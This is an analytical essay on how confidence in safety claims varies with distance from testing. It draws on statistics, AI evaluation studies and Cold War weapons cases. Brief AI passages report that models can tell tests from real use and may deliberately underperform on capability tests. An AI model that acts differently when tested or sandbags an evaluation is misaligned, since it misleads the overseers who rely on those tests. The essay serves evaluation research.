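# Organisational distance between safety testers and decision-makers, and confidence in safety claims

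## What is a safety claim, and how much can testing support?

A safety claim is a statement, made to justify a decision, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Missile programmes, space agencies and AI companies depend on such claims. In many of them, the people who test a system are not the ones who approve it, and the testers often have more doubts than the approvers. Organisational distance is how far a person is from the testing in rank, employer, reporting line or access to the raw results. Since the 1980s, historians, sociologists and engineers have asked whether confidence grows with that distance and whether the more confident people are wrong when it does. Confidence does not always grow with distance, since some builders have been surer of a system than the evidence justified, and some leaders have acted on their testers' doubts.

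When a tester reports "no failure in these trials" and a leader announces "the system is safe", the leader is assuming that the trials resembled real use, that each trial was a new chance to fail rather than a repeat of the last, and that the testers would have noticed a failure. The leader is also assuming that the testers ran enough trials to rule out the failure rate that matters, and that the system going into service is the one they tested. Calling the system safe also involves a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which no test can provide.

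As keyhole surgery spread in the early 1990s, surgeons began to report series of patients with no deaths or even no complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) collected published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel, and calculated how high the risk could still be. Nobody disputed the zero counts, but the upper limit on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series. One of the papers had called keyhole removal of the appendix "the method of choice", which Eypasch and colleagues thought premature or even irresponsible on the basis of a single series.

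*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recommends checking exactly what is being claimed, what the testers tested, and whether the two match. The brief focuses on claims about what AI models can do, but the same checks work for safety claims.

### Testers, builders and decision-makers

A tester runs or analyses the tests on which a safety claim rests. A builder designs or makes the system. A decision-maker has the authority to approve, delay or stop its use. One person can hold two of these roles, and a firm that builds an AI model normally tests it too. "The engineers" is a poor name for any of these groups, because the engineer who designed a valve may think very differently about it from the engineer who saw it stick during a test.

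Someone can be distant from safety testing in one way and close to it in another. Rank is the number of management layers between a person and the test bench. Employer matters because a contractor's staff and a government customer stand to lose different things from a bad result. Reporting line determines who decides a tester's pay and promotion, and whether that person also has a launch date to meet. Access to raw results separates people who can open the logs from those who see only a slide. A vice-president who reads the logs is distant in rank but close in access, while an outside auditor who works from the company's own summary is distant in both employer and access.

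Distance from the programme can help testing even where distance from the evidence hurts it. NASA sends the software of its most important missions to a separate checking team, which it funds and manages apart from the project being checked. The guidance for *SWE-141*, the NASA requirement that governs this, divides the team's independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. Similarly, a tester is independent if their pay, career and reporting line do not depend on the programme under test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits of AI companies, with cooling-off periods for people who move between auditor and client, and public registers of conflicts of interest. These rules cover who testers work for and report to, but not their access, which the company has to grant separately.

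### Three things that pass for a confidence gap

People use "the managers were overconfident" to mean at least three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

The mildest claim is that testers and decision-makers differ in confidence. To show this, a researcher has to ask both groups the same question at about the same time and get their answers in the same units. Recollections gathered after an accident are weak evidence because everyone already knows the outcome. Even a well-documented difference doesn't show which group was right.

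Overconfidence is more confidence than the evidence supports, and the best way to check for it is to compare the estimate with what happened. Suppose a manager puts the chance of losing a rocket at 1 in 100,000 per launch, an engineer puts it at 1 in 100 (both figures circulated at NASA in 1986), and the twenty-fifth launch fails. The chance of at least one loss in 25 launches is about 1 in 4,000 if the manager is right and 22% if the engineer is right, so the accident is strong evidence against the manager's estimate and hardly any against the engineer's. If the manager had said 1 in 200, the same accident would have done very little to show whose estimate was better.

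A series of forecasts is a better test of safety claims than a single disaster. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at OpenAI to make safety claims that can be checked against outcomes. The team had a new model write the next reply in real past conversations, counted the misbehaviour, and used the count to forecast how often users would encounter it. For one model, GPT-5.4, they froze the forecasts before anyone on the team looked at the outcome data. Across several releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The team predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. For that model, the forecasts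 also did no better overall than assuming it would misbehave as often as its predecessor. These results are mixed, but readers can compare the forecasts with what happened, which they can't do with a statement like "we are confident the model is safe".

The third meaning is a public statement stronger than the speaker's private belief. The evidence has to show what that same person believed at the time, through a memo, meeting minutes or testimony. Comparing a chief executive's speech with a test engineer's email cannot show this, because two people may sincerely disagree. Stanford HAI says companies may overstate what their models can do "intentionally or unintentionally", and the published claim alone will rarely be enough to tell which.

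A safety claim can be true even when people are more confident in it than the direct evidence allows. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that the service records of recent airliners had borne out safety claims that testing could not have proved beforehand. However, engineers who were no less competent were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

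Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The space shuttle made 24 clean flights before the loss of Challenger, a record compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 9. (The full equation gives 11.7%; the shortcut, which is slightly less accurate for small n, gives 1 in 8.) Supporting a rate of 1 in 100,000 by flying alone would take about 300,000 clean flights, or more than 5,700 years at one flight a week.

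The true rate was not necessarily 1 in 9. Twenty-four clean flights are consistent with a rate of 1 in 100,000, and nearly as consistent with a rate of 1 in 100, which would still produce such a record 79% of the time. The manager and the engineer can both take the record as confirmation, but it should shift the odds between their two figures by a factor of only about 1.3, towards the lower rate.

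A test that finds no failures is much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the difference for a set of 520 harmful requests, the size of a widely used public test for AI models. If the model passes them all, the odds that it misbehaves on 0.5% of requests rather than 1% rise almost fourteenfold. The odds that it misbehaves on 1 in 2,000 requests rather than 1 in 1,000 rise by a factor of only about 1.3. Kaur concludes that such tests are informative about frequent harms but provide almost no information about rare ones, and that a tester can work out which case applies before running anything.

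Engineers of safety-critical software encountered the same limit on testing decades ago. Littlewood calculates that a reactor's protection system must handle about 4,600 demands without failure to give 99% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. For no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, it must handle about 46,000. Aircraft controls have to meet far stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions and found that a single copy of the software would run for over a million years, on average, before it failed once. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

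Fixing a fault found in testing may introduce a new one, so Littlewood's cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as a new program and start counting tests again from zero. An AI company that retrains a model after a bad result faces the same difficulty.

A reasonable objection to relying on 3/n is that the formula uses only the trial results, while people who approve a rocket or a reactor also know its design, the physics, the record of similar systems and the results of inspections. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that an analyst should include such knowledge in the calculation openly, and that a deliberately pessimistic bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision.

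That seems right, so a leader may reasonably be more confident than the number of tests alone would justify. But the other evidence has to be good enough to support the extra confidence, and Littlewood doubts that it usually is. A careful development process, for instance, is weak evidence of how reliable a particular program is. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, experts weighed tests, code analysis and the development record of the protection software together. They agreed that the combined evidence supported a figure of 1 in 1,000, but not the 1 in 10,000 originally required. A second look at the wider plant showed that 1 in 1,000 was enough, and the claim was weakened to match the evidence.

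### Five hundred failed attacks on an AI model

Suppose testers make 500 attempts to get an AI model to misbehave, and all 500 fail. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of misbehaviour, or about 1 in 170 attempts. That is a loose limit for a product with millions of users, and it holds only for attempts like the ones the testers made.

One reason is that the 500 prompts may not be 500 separate trials. Testers often write many variants of a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template, the standard correction reduces the 500 prompts to the equivalent of about 147 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 2%. Skilled attackers also adjust each attempt based on the last. Kaur counts a hundred such probes by one expert as a single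 trial because they belong to one campaign.

Support for a safety claim also depends on how closely the test matches real use. Finding no failures in one population of requests puts no limit on the failure rate in another, unless something links the two. Williams and colleagues report that OpenAI keeps a set of hard test prompts drawn from real conversations in which earlier models had gone wrong. Four successive models produced no unsafe answers to the prompts on extremist content. Among real users, the rate of unsafe answers on extremist content rose, fell and rose again across those models, ranging from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

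Models can also tell tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. Nobody can therefore assume that the model behaved the same in both settings, though the result does not prove that it behaved better because it noticed it was being tested.

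A small test can miss harmful answers that appear at the scale of real use, even when the test requests match real ones exactly. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses once may draw a harmful answer on the thousandth try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found requests that produced harmful answers only after 10,000 samples or more. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study done at Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such rare failures by measuring how close each test request came to drawing out the harmful answer and extrapolating from the worst few. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their method adds the assumption that the pattern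 among the worst requests in a small sample continues in a large one.

### Why tests of dangerous ability give a floor

Some tests measure what a determined user could get a model to do, such as break into a computer network or help make a weapon. Success proves that the model has the ability, but testers can miss an ability because of limits on their skill, tools or time. These tests therefore give a lower bound on what the model can do, while a safety claim requires an upper bound.

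*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from computer security. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, without retraining it. The model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A company that took 5% as the limit of the model's ability might have placed it below a capability threshold, the level at which the company's own rules require stronger safeguards.

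Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, can skew test results in either direction. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government AI institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that poor elicitation hides abilities the model has, and that elicitation tuned too closely to the test can also distort the estimate.

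Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests of this kind cannot establish an upper bound under present methods. Kaur is slightly more optimistic, because testers can first try their procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability and on one known to lack it. If the procedure detects the ability nine times in ten in the first model and falsely reports it one time in ten in the second, then a single failure to detect it in a new model multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by nine. If the two rates are equal, a failure to detect it provides no evidence. The calculation is also invalid if the new model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build the capable reference models that this check requires, but almost none publish how often their tests detect the ability in them.

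## Were missile engineers less certain than the people who ran their programmes?

During the cold war, neither superpower flew an intercontinental missile along the route it would have taken in a war. American crews fired their test missiles west from California across the Pacific, whereas a real attack on the Soviet Union would have gone north over the Arctic. Any estimate of the missiles' wartime accuracy therefore relied on extrapolating from one route to another, and people in and around the programmes disagreed about how far to trust the extrapolation. The best-known theory of how confidence varies with distance from testing, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough", came out of that disagreement.

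### How engineers inferred accuracy

A warhead aimed at a city can miss by a kilometre and still destroy it, but a missile silo is much harder to destroy. Bunn and Tsipis estimated in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (1983) that after a flight of up to 10,000 kilometres, a half-megaton warhead had to explode within about 300 metres of an American silo to destroy it. If missiles could do that reliably, one side might wipe out the other's land-based missiles in a surprise attack. In the late 1970s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was about to gain this ability, and that fear became the main argument for a new American missile, the MX.

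Missiles of that period steered themselves only in the first minutes of flight. Instruments measured acceleration, and a computer used the readings to work out the missile's position and correct its course. Such instruments can't measure gravity, so engineers had to load a model of the Earth's gravity field before launch. Once released, the warhead fell freely and hit the atmosphere at about seven kilometres a second. Wind, air density and uneven burning of the nose cone could then push it off course. Guidance errors and re-entry errors could each cause a miss of 100 metres or more, and errors in the gravity model could add tens of metres.

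Two numbers describe where the warheads land. The circular error probable, or CEP, is the radius of the circle that contains half of the impacts. The bias is the distance from the centre of the scatter to the target. A rifle that groups its shots tightly but always to the left of the bullseye has a small CEP and a large bias. Writers on missiles centre the circle on different points. Bunn and Tsipis centred it on the average point of impact, so their CEP excludes bias, while others centred it on the target, which includes the bias.

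If a warhead's errors are random, unbiased and equally large in every direction, its chance of landing within a distance R of its target is 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²). Bunn and Tsipis took a CEP of 250 metres for the SS-19, one of the two Soviet missiles that most worried American planners. If a warhead must land within 300 metres of a silo to destroy it, the formula gives a 63% chance of success with one warhead and 86% with two. Allowing for a quarter of the missiles to fail lowers the two-warhead figure to 72%, close to what the US Joint Chiefs of Staff were quoting at the time.

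A bias of 100 metres makes little difference to this result, lowering the single-warhead figure from 63% to about 59%. A bias of 300 metres would lower it to about 35%, even if the warheads' scatter stayed the same. Bias can also affect many missiles at once. In an attack with 2,000 warheads, errors that vary independently from one warhead to the next will average out, but an error that all the warheads share, such as a mistake in the gravity model, will not.

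The United States usually gave a newly deployed type of missile 25 to 30 flight tests, followed by five to ten a year. The Air Force picked a missile at random from those on duty and told its crew to bring it to alert, recording a failure if they could not. It then moved the missile to Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, replaced the warheads with measuring equipment, and fired it at Kwajalein lagoon in the Marshall Islands. Analysts spent months studying the radar, telescope and radio data, so they learned much more than whether the missile had hit.

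Even so, 25 independent impacts would determine a CEP only to within about 20% either way, at 95% confidence. For a missile with a CEP of 250 metres, they would locate the centre of the scatter to within about 100 metres. That is good enough for most purposes, but it locates the centre only for flights to Kwajalein. Flights over one route can't reveal gravity errors on another, and the air over Kwajalein is among the calmest in the world. The Soviet Union had a similar problem, because it flew most of its tests over 6,500 kilometres, though many of its wartime routes were nearly 10,000 kilometres long.

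Moving the missile to California also changed the test. Leitenberg (1985) pointed out in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, fired its test missiles from working silos. When the Air Force tried to launch a Minuteman from an operational silo in the late 1960s, it failed four times in a row.

### The dispute over bias

The physicist Richard Garwin worked at IBM, had been a presidential science adviser and sat on the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. In 1980 he explained his doubts to the journalists Andrew and Alexander Cockburn, who published them that November in *The Myth of Missile Accuracy*, an article in The New York Review of Books. Garwin said the bias changed whenever engineers fired a new model over the old range, or an old model over a slightly different range, and that nobody had ever calculated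 the change beforehand. Engineers adjusted the instruments after each shot until the missiles landed where they should. In a war they would fire over a new range in a new direction, with no practice shots.

The Cockburns put this to the Defense Department. Colonel Alan MacLaren, who worked in the office responsible for strategic missiles, replied that gravity and the atmosphere could not be ignored but were "unimportant if we have done our homework right". He said the department understood them well enough for its missiles to destroy silos. MacLaren may have been correct, but his claim depended on modelling of the polar route that no test flight had checked. Albert Vosburgh, who had earlier held a senior Air Force post for strategic systems, told the Cockburns that people should take Garwin's technical arguments seriously.

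The Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, had already sided with the doubters. On 4 March 1974 he told a closed Senate hearing, in testimony the government later declassified, that flights from the California range did little to show how accurately missiles would fly from their bases to the Soviet Union, and that nobody could ever know the real figure. With any loss of accuracy in operation, he said, the American ability to destroy silos "goes to the dogs very quickly". He wanted both American presidents and Soviet leaders to understand that neither side could be confident of a successful first strike.

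So the head of the department was openly less certain in 1974 than a colonel several levels below that post was in 1980. If confidence simply rose with rank, the reverse would be true. Schlesinger's doubts may have been convenient, though. Leitenberg records that Schlesinger had begun new programmes to improve missile accuracy in 1973 and was promoting plans for selective strikes on military targets. Some senators had worried for years that more accurate missiles would look like preparation for a first strike, and he could answer them by saying that accuracy would always be uncertain. Still, his technical reasons were much the same as Garwin's, even though Garwin was arguing for a different policy.

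Bunn and Tsipis took a position between Garwin and MacLaren. They thought testing and analysis should remove most of the bias from the guidance system itself, and that any remaining bias below about 100 metres hardly mattered. They thought no one could rule out a larger bias from gravity, wind or air density. They also considered modest bad luck for the attacker in accuracy, reliability, explosive power, silo strength or interference between warheads. Any one of these would reduce the share of silos destroyed from 72% to between 65% and 68%. All of them together would reduce it to 45%, even without serious bias.

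According to Bunn and Tsipis, Congress and the public generally saw the projected results of a nearly flawless attack. There was a good reason for this, since defence planners have to allow for the enemy's missiles being as good as they might plausibly be. Harold Brown, the second defence secretary after Schlesinger, said in August 1980 that an attack could destroy the land-based missiles within a very short time, but he described this as an assumption for planning purposes. A high figure used in that way is a precaution, but it becomes overconfidence when someone, especially the attacker, treats it as a forecast.

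The attack never happened, so its outcome can't settle the argument. The closest thing to a check came in March 1985, when American intelligence agencies concluded that the SS-19 was more than a third less accurate than they had thought. Leitenberg reports that this reduced the estimated chance of one warhead destroying a silo from 51% to 32%. The revision counts against the people who had been sure of the earlier estimates of Soviet accuracy. It is weaker evidence about American missiles, because the Americans were inferring Soviet accuracy from a distance and could not see where the Soviet testers had been aiming.

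Holland and Hoover found that bias became a prominent issue only late in the debate over the MX missile, in 1981 and 1982, when the programme was well under way.

The Cockburns' 1980 article is a partisan source. Leslie Gelb, a former State Department official who appears in it, complained in a published exchange of letters (Gelb, Cockburn and Cockburn, 1981) that they had distorted his views by making accuracy central to them. He did not dispute the statements from Garwin, MacLaren or Schlesinger. A bigger limitation for comparing testers with managers is that none of those three ran missile tests. Garwin was an expert adviser, Schlesinger was a decision-maker and MacLaren was an officer on the Pentagon staff. Their dispute shows that well-informed people disagreed, but it does not show what the testers thought.

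### A programme director who was told there were no problems

The Minuteman II entered service in 1966 with an official CEP of 600 yards (about 550 metres). At a Pentagon meeting in January 1967, its programme director, Brigadier General Arthur Cruikshank, half-heartedly began the standard presentation, then gave up. Ernest Fitzgerald, then a senior Air Force official for management systems, described the scene in his memoir *The High Priests of Waste* (1972), which the Cockburns quote. Cruikshank said that when he took over the previous summer, people had told him that Minuteman was the best programme in the Air Force and had no problems. Those briefings had sounded "too good to be true", and they were wrong. About 40% of the new missiles were out of action, and further questioning revealed that their guidance systems had failed.

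This is a very direct example of bad news failing to reach the person in charge. Somebody in the programme must have known about the broken guidance systems, since there were missiles in silos that could not fly, but the director did not know when he arrived. An accuracy figure of 600 yards also meant little for a missile that could not be launched, and someone reading the official CEP would have had no reason to suspect the problem.

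But this story is one man's recollection, published five years after the meeting, and Fitzgerald was arguing against military waste. Leitenberg repeats the 40% figure but cites Fitzgerald for it, so his account is not independent corroboration. The story also doesn't show a director who stayed confident, because Cruikshank found out the truth within months and told his superiors, though under some pressure.

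Officials can also sound confident when the faults are well known. The Los Angeles Times' *Air Force Defends MX as Best Missile System in World* reported that in 1987 the Air Force was still praising the MX while eight of the 22 missiles it had deployed were waiting for working guidance systems. Air Force officials knew about the problem but did not think it damaged their overall claim.

### The certainty trough

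MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, spent much of the 1980s studying how people came to agree on facts about missile guidance. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he interviewed engineers who had designed guidance systems and people who had managed, bought or criticised them. He wanted to know why some treated a missile's accuracy as settled while others thought it very doubtful.

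*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) plots a curve of how uncertain people are about a technology against their distance from the production of knowledge about it. MacKenzie offers this curve because he thinks it is too simple to expect, as common sense suggests, that the people closest to a technology will trust it most and that ignorant outsiders will fear it.

The people who produce the knowledge, such as guidance engineers and the analysts who interpret test flights, are on the left. Their uncertainty is fairly high because they know how much judgement goes into an accuracy figure, including the adjustments needed to predict accuracy on another route from a test over the Pacific.

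Uncertainty then falls to its lowest point, the trough of the curve, among people who are committed to the programme and use its figures but did not produce them, such as managers, officers and officials who have to defend the budget. They see the finished figures but little of the argument behind them. They also belong to the institution that vouches for the figures, so they have less reason to look for problems.

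The curve rises again on the right, among people who distrust the institution or favour a different technology. In missile politics, these sceptics came from both ends of the political spectrum. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, preferred bombers and made the unreliability of missiles a campaign issue. Opponents of the MX later used similar doubts to argue for fewer weapons. Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, quotes MacKenzie's remark that people also used uncertainty about accuracy to argue for radio guidance and larger warheads.

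The trough fits some of the missile story well. Cruikshank, on taking office, was a good example of a manager who had received only the finished product, and MacLaren replied to Garwin as a committed user would be expected to. Schlesinger fits badly because he was committed to the missile force and far from the test range, yet very uncertain about accuracy.

MacKenzie calls the curve schematic and says that several pieces of research "suggest" it, which is a fair description. He drew it to summarise what he had learned from interviews and documents. He did not plot it from a survey in which guidance engineers, managers and critics all estimated the same missile's accuracy. The curve has no units, and it does not show whose confidence was justified. Interviews can reveal engineers' private doubts and the reasons for them, but they are a poor way to measure whether those doubts are typical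 or how much larger they are than a manager's.

A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objects that the curve's horizontal axis does not measure any single thing. People in the middle differ from those on the left in how close they are to the testing, but from those on the right mainly in their politics and branch of the military. The objection is sound. Garwin, for example, has no obvious place on the curve, because he was close to the evidence and had no stake in the programme.

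### Two rival accounts

The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, has a simpler explanation. He says in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015) that in science, as in love, "distance lends enchantment". Experiments depend on skills that nobody can fully write down, so when two laboratories get different results, each can argue that the other did the work badly, and the argument may never end. People further from the laboratory see the result but not these difficulties, so it looks more decisive to them than to the people who produced it.

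Collins adds that a finding can look decisively wrong from a distance as well as decisively right. MacKenzie places the hostile outsiders at the uncertain end of the curve, but a politician who is sure that the missiles will miss is not uncertain. The two accounts conflict if the curve measures how unsure people are of their own opinion, but not if it measures distrust of the missile. A researcher could measure distrust and uncertainty separately by asking each person for a best estimate of the CEP and a range around it.

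The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen challenged the producers' end of the curve. For *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) she observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. She found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting faults in their own models. They had put years into the work and had professional reasons to present it well, and some of the scientists around them knew the real atmosphere better. She also found it hard to say who counted as a producer, because a climate model combines parts written by different groups, and a modeller who built one part is a user of the rest.

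These accounts make different predictions about testers who are not builders, such as an analyst who works out where the warheads landed but had no part in designing the guidance system. MacKenzie's account implies that the analyst and the designer should both have doubts, because both produce knowledge about accuracy. Collins's account implies that each should doubt their own work, so the analyst will worry about the test data but may trust the gyroscopes too much. Lahsen's findings suggest that the designer will often be more confident and the analyst more likely to notice what is wrong. MacKenzie's missile research can't show which account is right, because his category of knowledge producers includes both designers and test analysts.

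## Did the same gap appear in other weapons programmes?

Some other American weapons programmes left better evidence than the dispute over missile accuracy, because Congress sent investigators to read the classified records and report what each side had believed. The investigators looked into nuclear warheads that might go off by accident, the Bradley armoured vehicle, and the Patriot missiles that defended Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. People disagreed sharply in all three cases, but the doubters were not always those closest to the tests.

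### Accidents with nuclear warheads

A nuclear warhead contains ordinary explosive, which starts the nuclear reaction by crushing a plutonium core. A fire or a plane crash might set off the explosive and scatter the plutonium or, in the worst case, cause a nuclear explosion. In 1968 Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official for nuclear weapons, limited the chance of faulty components causing a nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel of physicists led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, gives these limits.

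Under the rule of three, engineers would need three million accidents without a nuclear explosion to support a limit of one in a million per accident. They instead use fault trees, diagrams of every combination of failures that could lead to a detonation, and estimate the chance of each. Drell's panel noted that this also takes "a certain amount of good judgment".

In 1972 Sandia National Laboratory, which fits warheads into complete weapons, developed a safer firing system. Two switches called strong links keep the warhead from arming. One closes only when an operator enters a code, and the other only when it senses the motion of a real flight. A third part, the weak link, breaks in a fire and leaves the warhead unable to arm. The first bomb with this system entered service in 1977, but many older weapons stayed in the stockpile without it. A presidential task group reported in 1985 that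 engineers had identified ways in 1973 to make the stockpile safer, and found it "distressing" that nobody began modifying weapons until 1984. In 1990 Drell's panel still complained that serious problems had gone unaddressed for years after people learned of them.

The delay was partly a choice about priorities. The government preferred to spend money on new weapons, and left old ones unmodified because it expected to replace them. An explosive that is much less likely to go off in a crash also has only about two-thirds of the energy per pound, so it makes a warhead heavier. An officer could agree with the engineers about the risk and still prefer the lighter warhead. But the panel also found that policy had rested on a belief that existing designs and handling procedures were safe enough, which is a claim about the risk itself.

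Distance from blame seems to have mattered more here than distance from the tests, since the engineers' findings had reached the government by 1973. The Defense and Energy departments shared responsibility for safety, and the Energy Department's senior nuclear weapons post had no permanent holder for more than three years before October 1990. The armed service that would use a weapon always chaired the two committees that reviewed its safety, and most committee members usually reported to that service. The panel saw a conflict between those members' careers and their duty to raise problems.

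In May 1990 Energy Department officials assured a Senate committee that all the warheads were now safe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990), testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories cast doubt on this. The directors ran the organisations that had designed the warheads, so here senior builders were less confident than the officials who oversaw them. After the doubts became public, the government took one type of short-range missile off bombers on alert. It also modified some nuclear artillery shells, so quickly that Drell's panel called the modification exemplary.

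No American nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, called the 45-year nuclear safety record "perfect". But that record cannot show that the old weapons met Walske's limits, because there were far fewer than three million accidents. In 1995 the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group, wrote in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that retirements and other changes had resolved most of the panel's concerns, and that the remaining weapons had full protection against accidental nuclear explosion. The engineers were right that safer designs were possible, but it is still unknown how dangerous the older ones were.

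### Shooting at the Bradley

The Bradley carries infantry into battle alongside tanks and has its own cannon and antitank missiles. In January 1986 the Army's vice chief of staff, General Maxwell Thurman, told a House subcommittee that eight years of rigorous testing justified the Army's confidence in it. The most recent tests had used 68 shots from antitank weapons, but only ten were at a fully loaded vehicle. The rest were at other configurations of the vehicle and its components.

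The Pentagon official who monitored the tests was much less reassured, reporting that most of the weapons did considerable damage, that ammunition stored inside was a major hazard to the crew, and that the Army had avoided losing the vehicle by aiming away from its critical areas. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government programmes for Congress, reviewed the dispute in *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) and concluded that the test conditions had made the Bradley look less vulnerable and that the results did not give a realistic picture of likely casualties.

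Thurman replied that the Army already knew some shots would destroy the vehicle and had no need to prove it, and that shots aimed at random would not produce usable data. The two sides also disagreed about how many people one shot would have injured: the Pentagon analyst counted five casualties and the Army three, because the Army did not count a ruptured eardrum. Thurman pointed out that the general sitting next to him had ruptured an eardrum in Vietnam and then won a medal in the same action.

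Both sides had watched the same shots and, Thurman said, agreed on the data, so distance from the tests can't explain their disagreement. A better explanation is their different exposure to blame, since the Army had a programme of nearly 7,000 vehicles to defend, while the monitor answered to the Secretary of Defense. The two sides were also arguing about different claims. Thurman claimed that an army with Bradleys would win battles it would otherwise lose, and that speed, firepower and tactics would protect the vehicles. Firing at a parked Bradley could show what happened after a hit, but not how often one would be hit.

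A similar argument delayed the Pentagon's wider programme of firing Soviet weapons at American vehicles. GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) found that the first armour tests began almost two years late, largely because the Secretary of Defense's office and the testers disagreed about the tests' purpose and how to run them. The office wanted to fire at vehicles loaded for combat. Its opponents preferred computer models, which could cover far more weapons and angles of attack than anyone could afford to test. In this case, the people demanding harsher tests worked closer to the top of the Pentagon than the professional testers, some of whom were on the more confident side.

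GAO also found something close to MacKenzie's explanation for the certainty trough. The most common measure in this work, the probability that a hit would knock out the vehicle, rested mainly on engineers' subjective judgement, and people who used the figures often did not know that. GAO showed that these users lacked a reason for doubt that the engineers had, but it did not measure how confident the users were.

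The loaded vehicles produced several surprises that other methods might have missed. *Historical Perspectives on Vulnerability/Lethality Analysis* (Klopcic and Reed, 1999) includes an Army official's recollection that five years of such tests had shown "significant variances" from the models. But GAO thought critics had somewhat overstated how badly the models predicted, and both camps claimed support from the same results. There were too few shots to settle much. If five out of ten hits knock out a vehicle, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 19% to 81%.

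The Army asked the National Research Council to resolve the dispute, and the council's committee found fault with both sides in 1989. According to the summary in the National Academies' *Board on Army Science and Technology Review of the Army's Assessment Methodology*, suitable models did not exist, and adding ever more detail to the existing ones was the wrong way to improve them. Tests on loaded vehicles were too few to give reliable statistics, but they were a useful independent check if the testers chose the shots at random. This finding went against Thurman's position. The committee added that cheaper engineering tests, done earlier, could have revealed many of the same problems.

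Congress had already passed a law, reprinted in the National Academies' *The Live Fire Test Legislation*, that barred major systems from moving beyond a low initial rate of production until they had completed realistic survivability tests. The law did little for the first Bradleys, because the Army would have bought more than 5,000 of the planned 6,882 before their live-fire tests ended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990) records that by 1990 the Army was adding armour, lining the turret to catch debris, and changing how the vehicle stored fuel and ammunition. The monitor had reported the ammunition as one of the hazards.

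### Patriot missiles in the Gulf War

During the 1991 Gulf War, the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, said the Patriot missile's record against Iraqi Scuds was 33 out of 33, and President George H. W. Bush put it at 41 out of 42, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*. By December 1991 the Army was claiming success against over 80% of the Scuds it had engaged in Saudi Arabia and over 50% in Israel. In April 1992 it lowered those figures to 70% and 40%, and had high confidence that Patriots had destroyed 25% of the warheads.

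These figures are not all comparable, because the Army's success rates included Scuds that a Patriot had supposedly knocked off course, whereas the 25% covered only destroyed warheads. Even so, the claims fell a long way in little more than a year, without any new fighting to change the result.

The Patriot began as an anti-aircraft missile. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), GAO testimony to Congress, explained that the Army had adapted it to stop Soviet missiles flying at up to 1.8 kilometres a second. Iraq's modified Scuds flew at 2.0 to 2.2 kilometres a second. The Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, altered the software in less than a week, but the Patriot still faced faster targets than it was designed for. The Scuds also tended to break up as they fell, which left the Patriot's radar with several possible targets.

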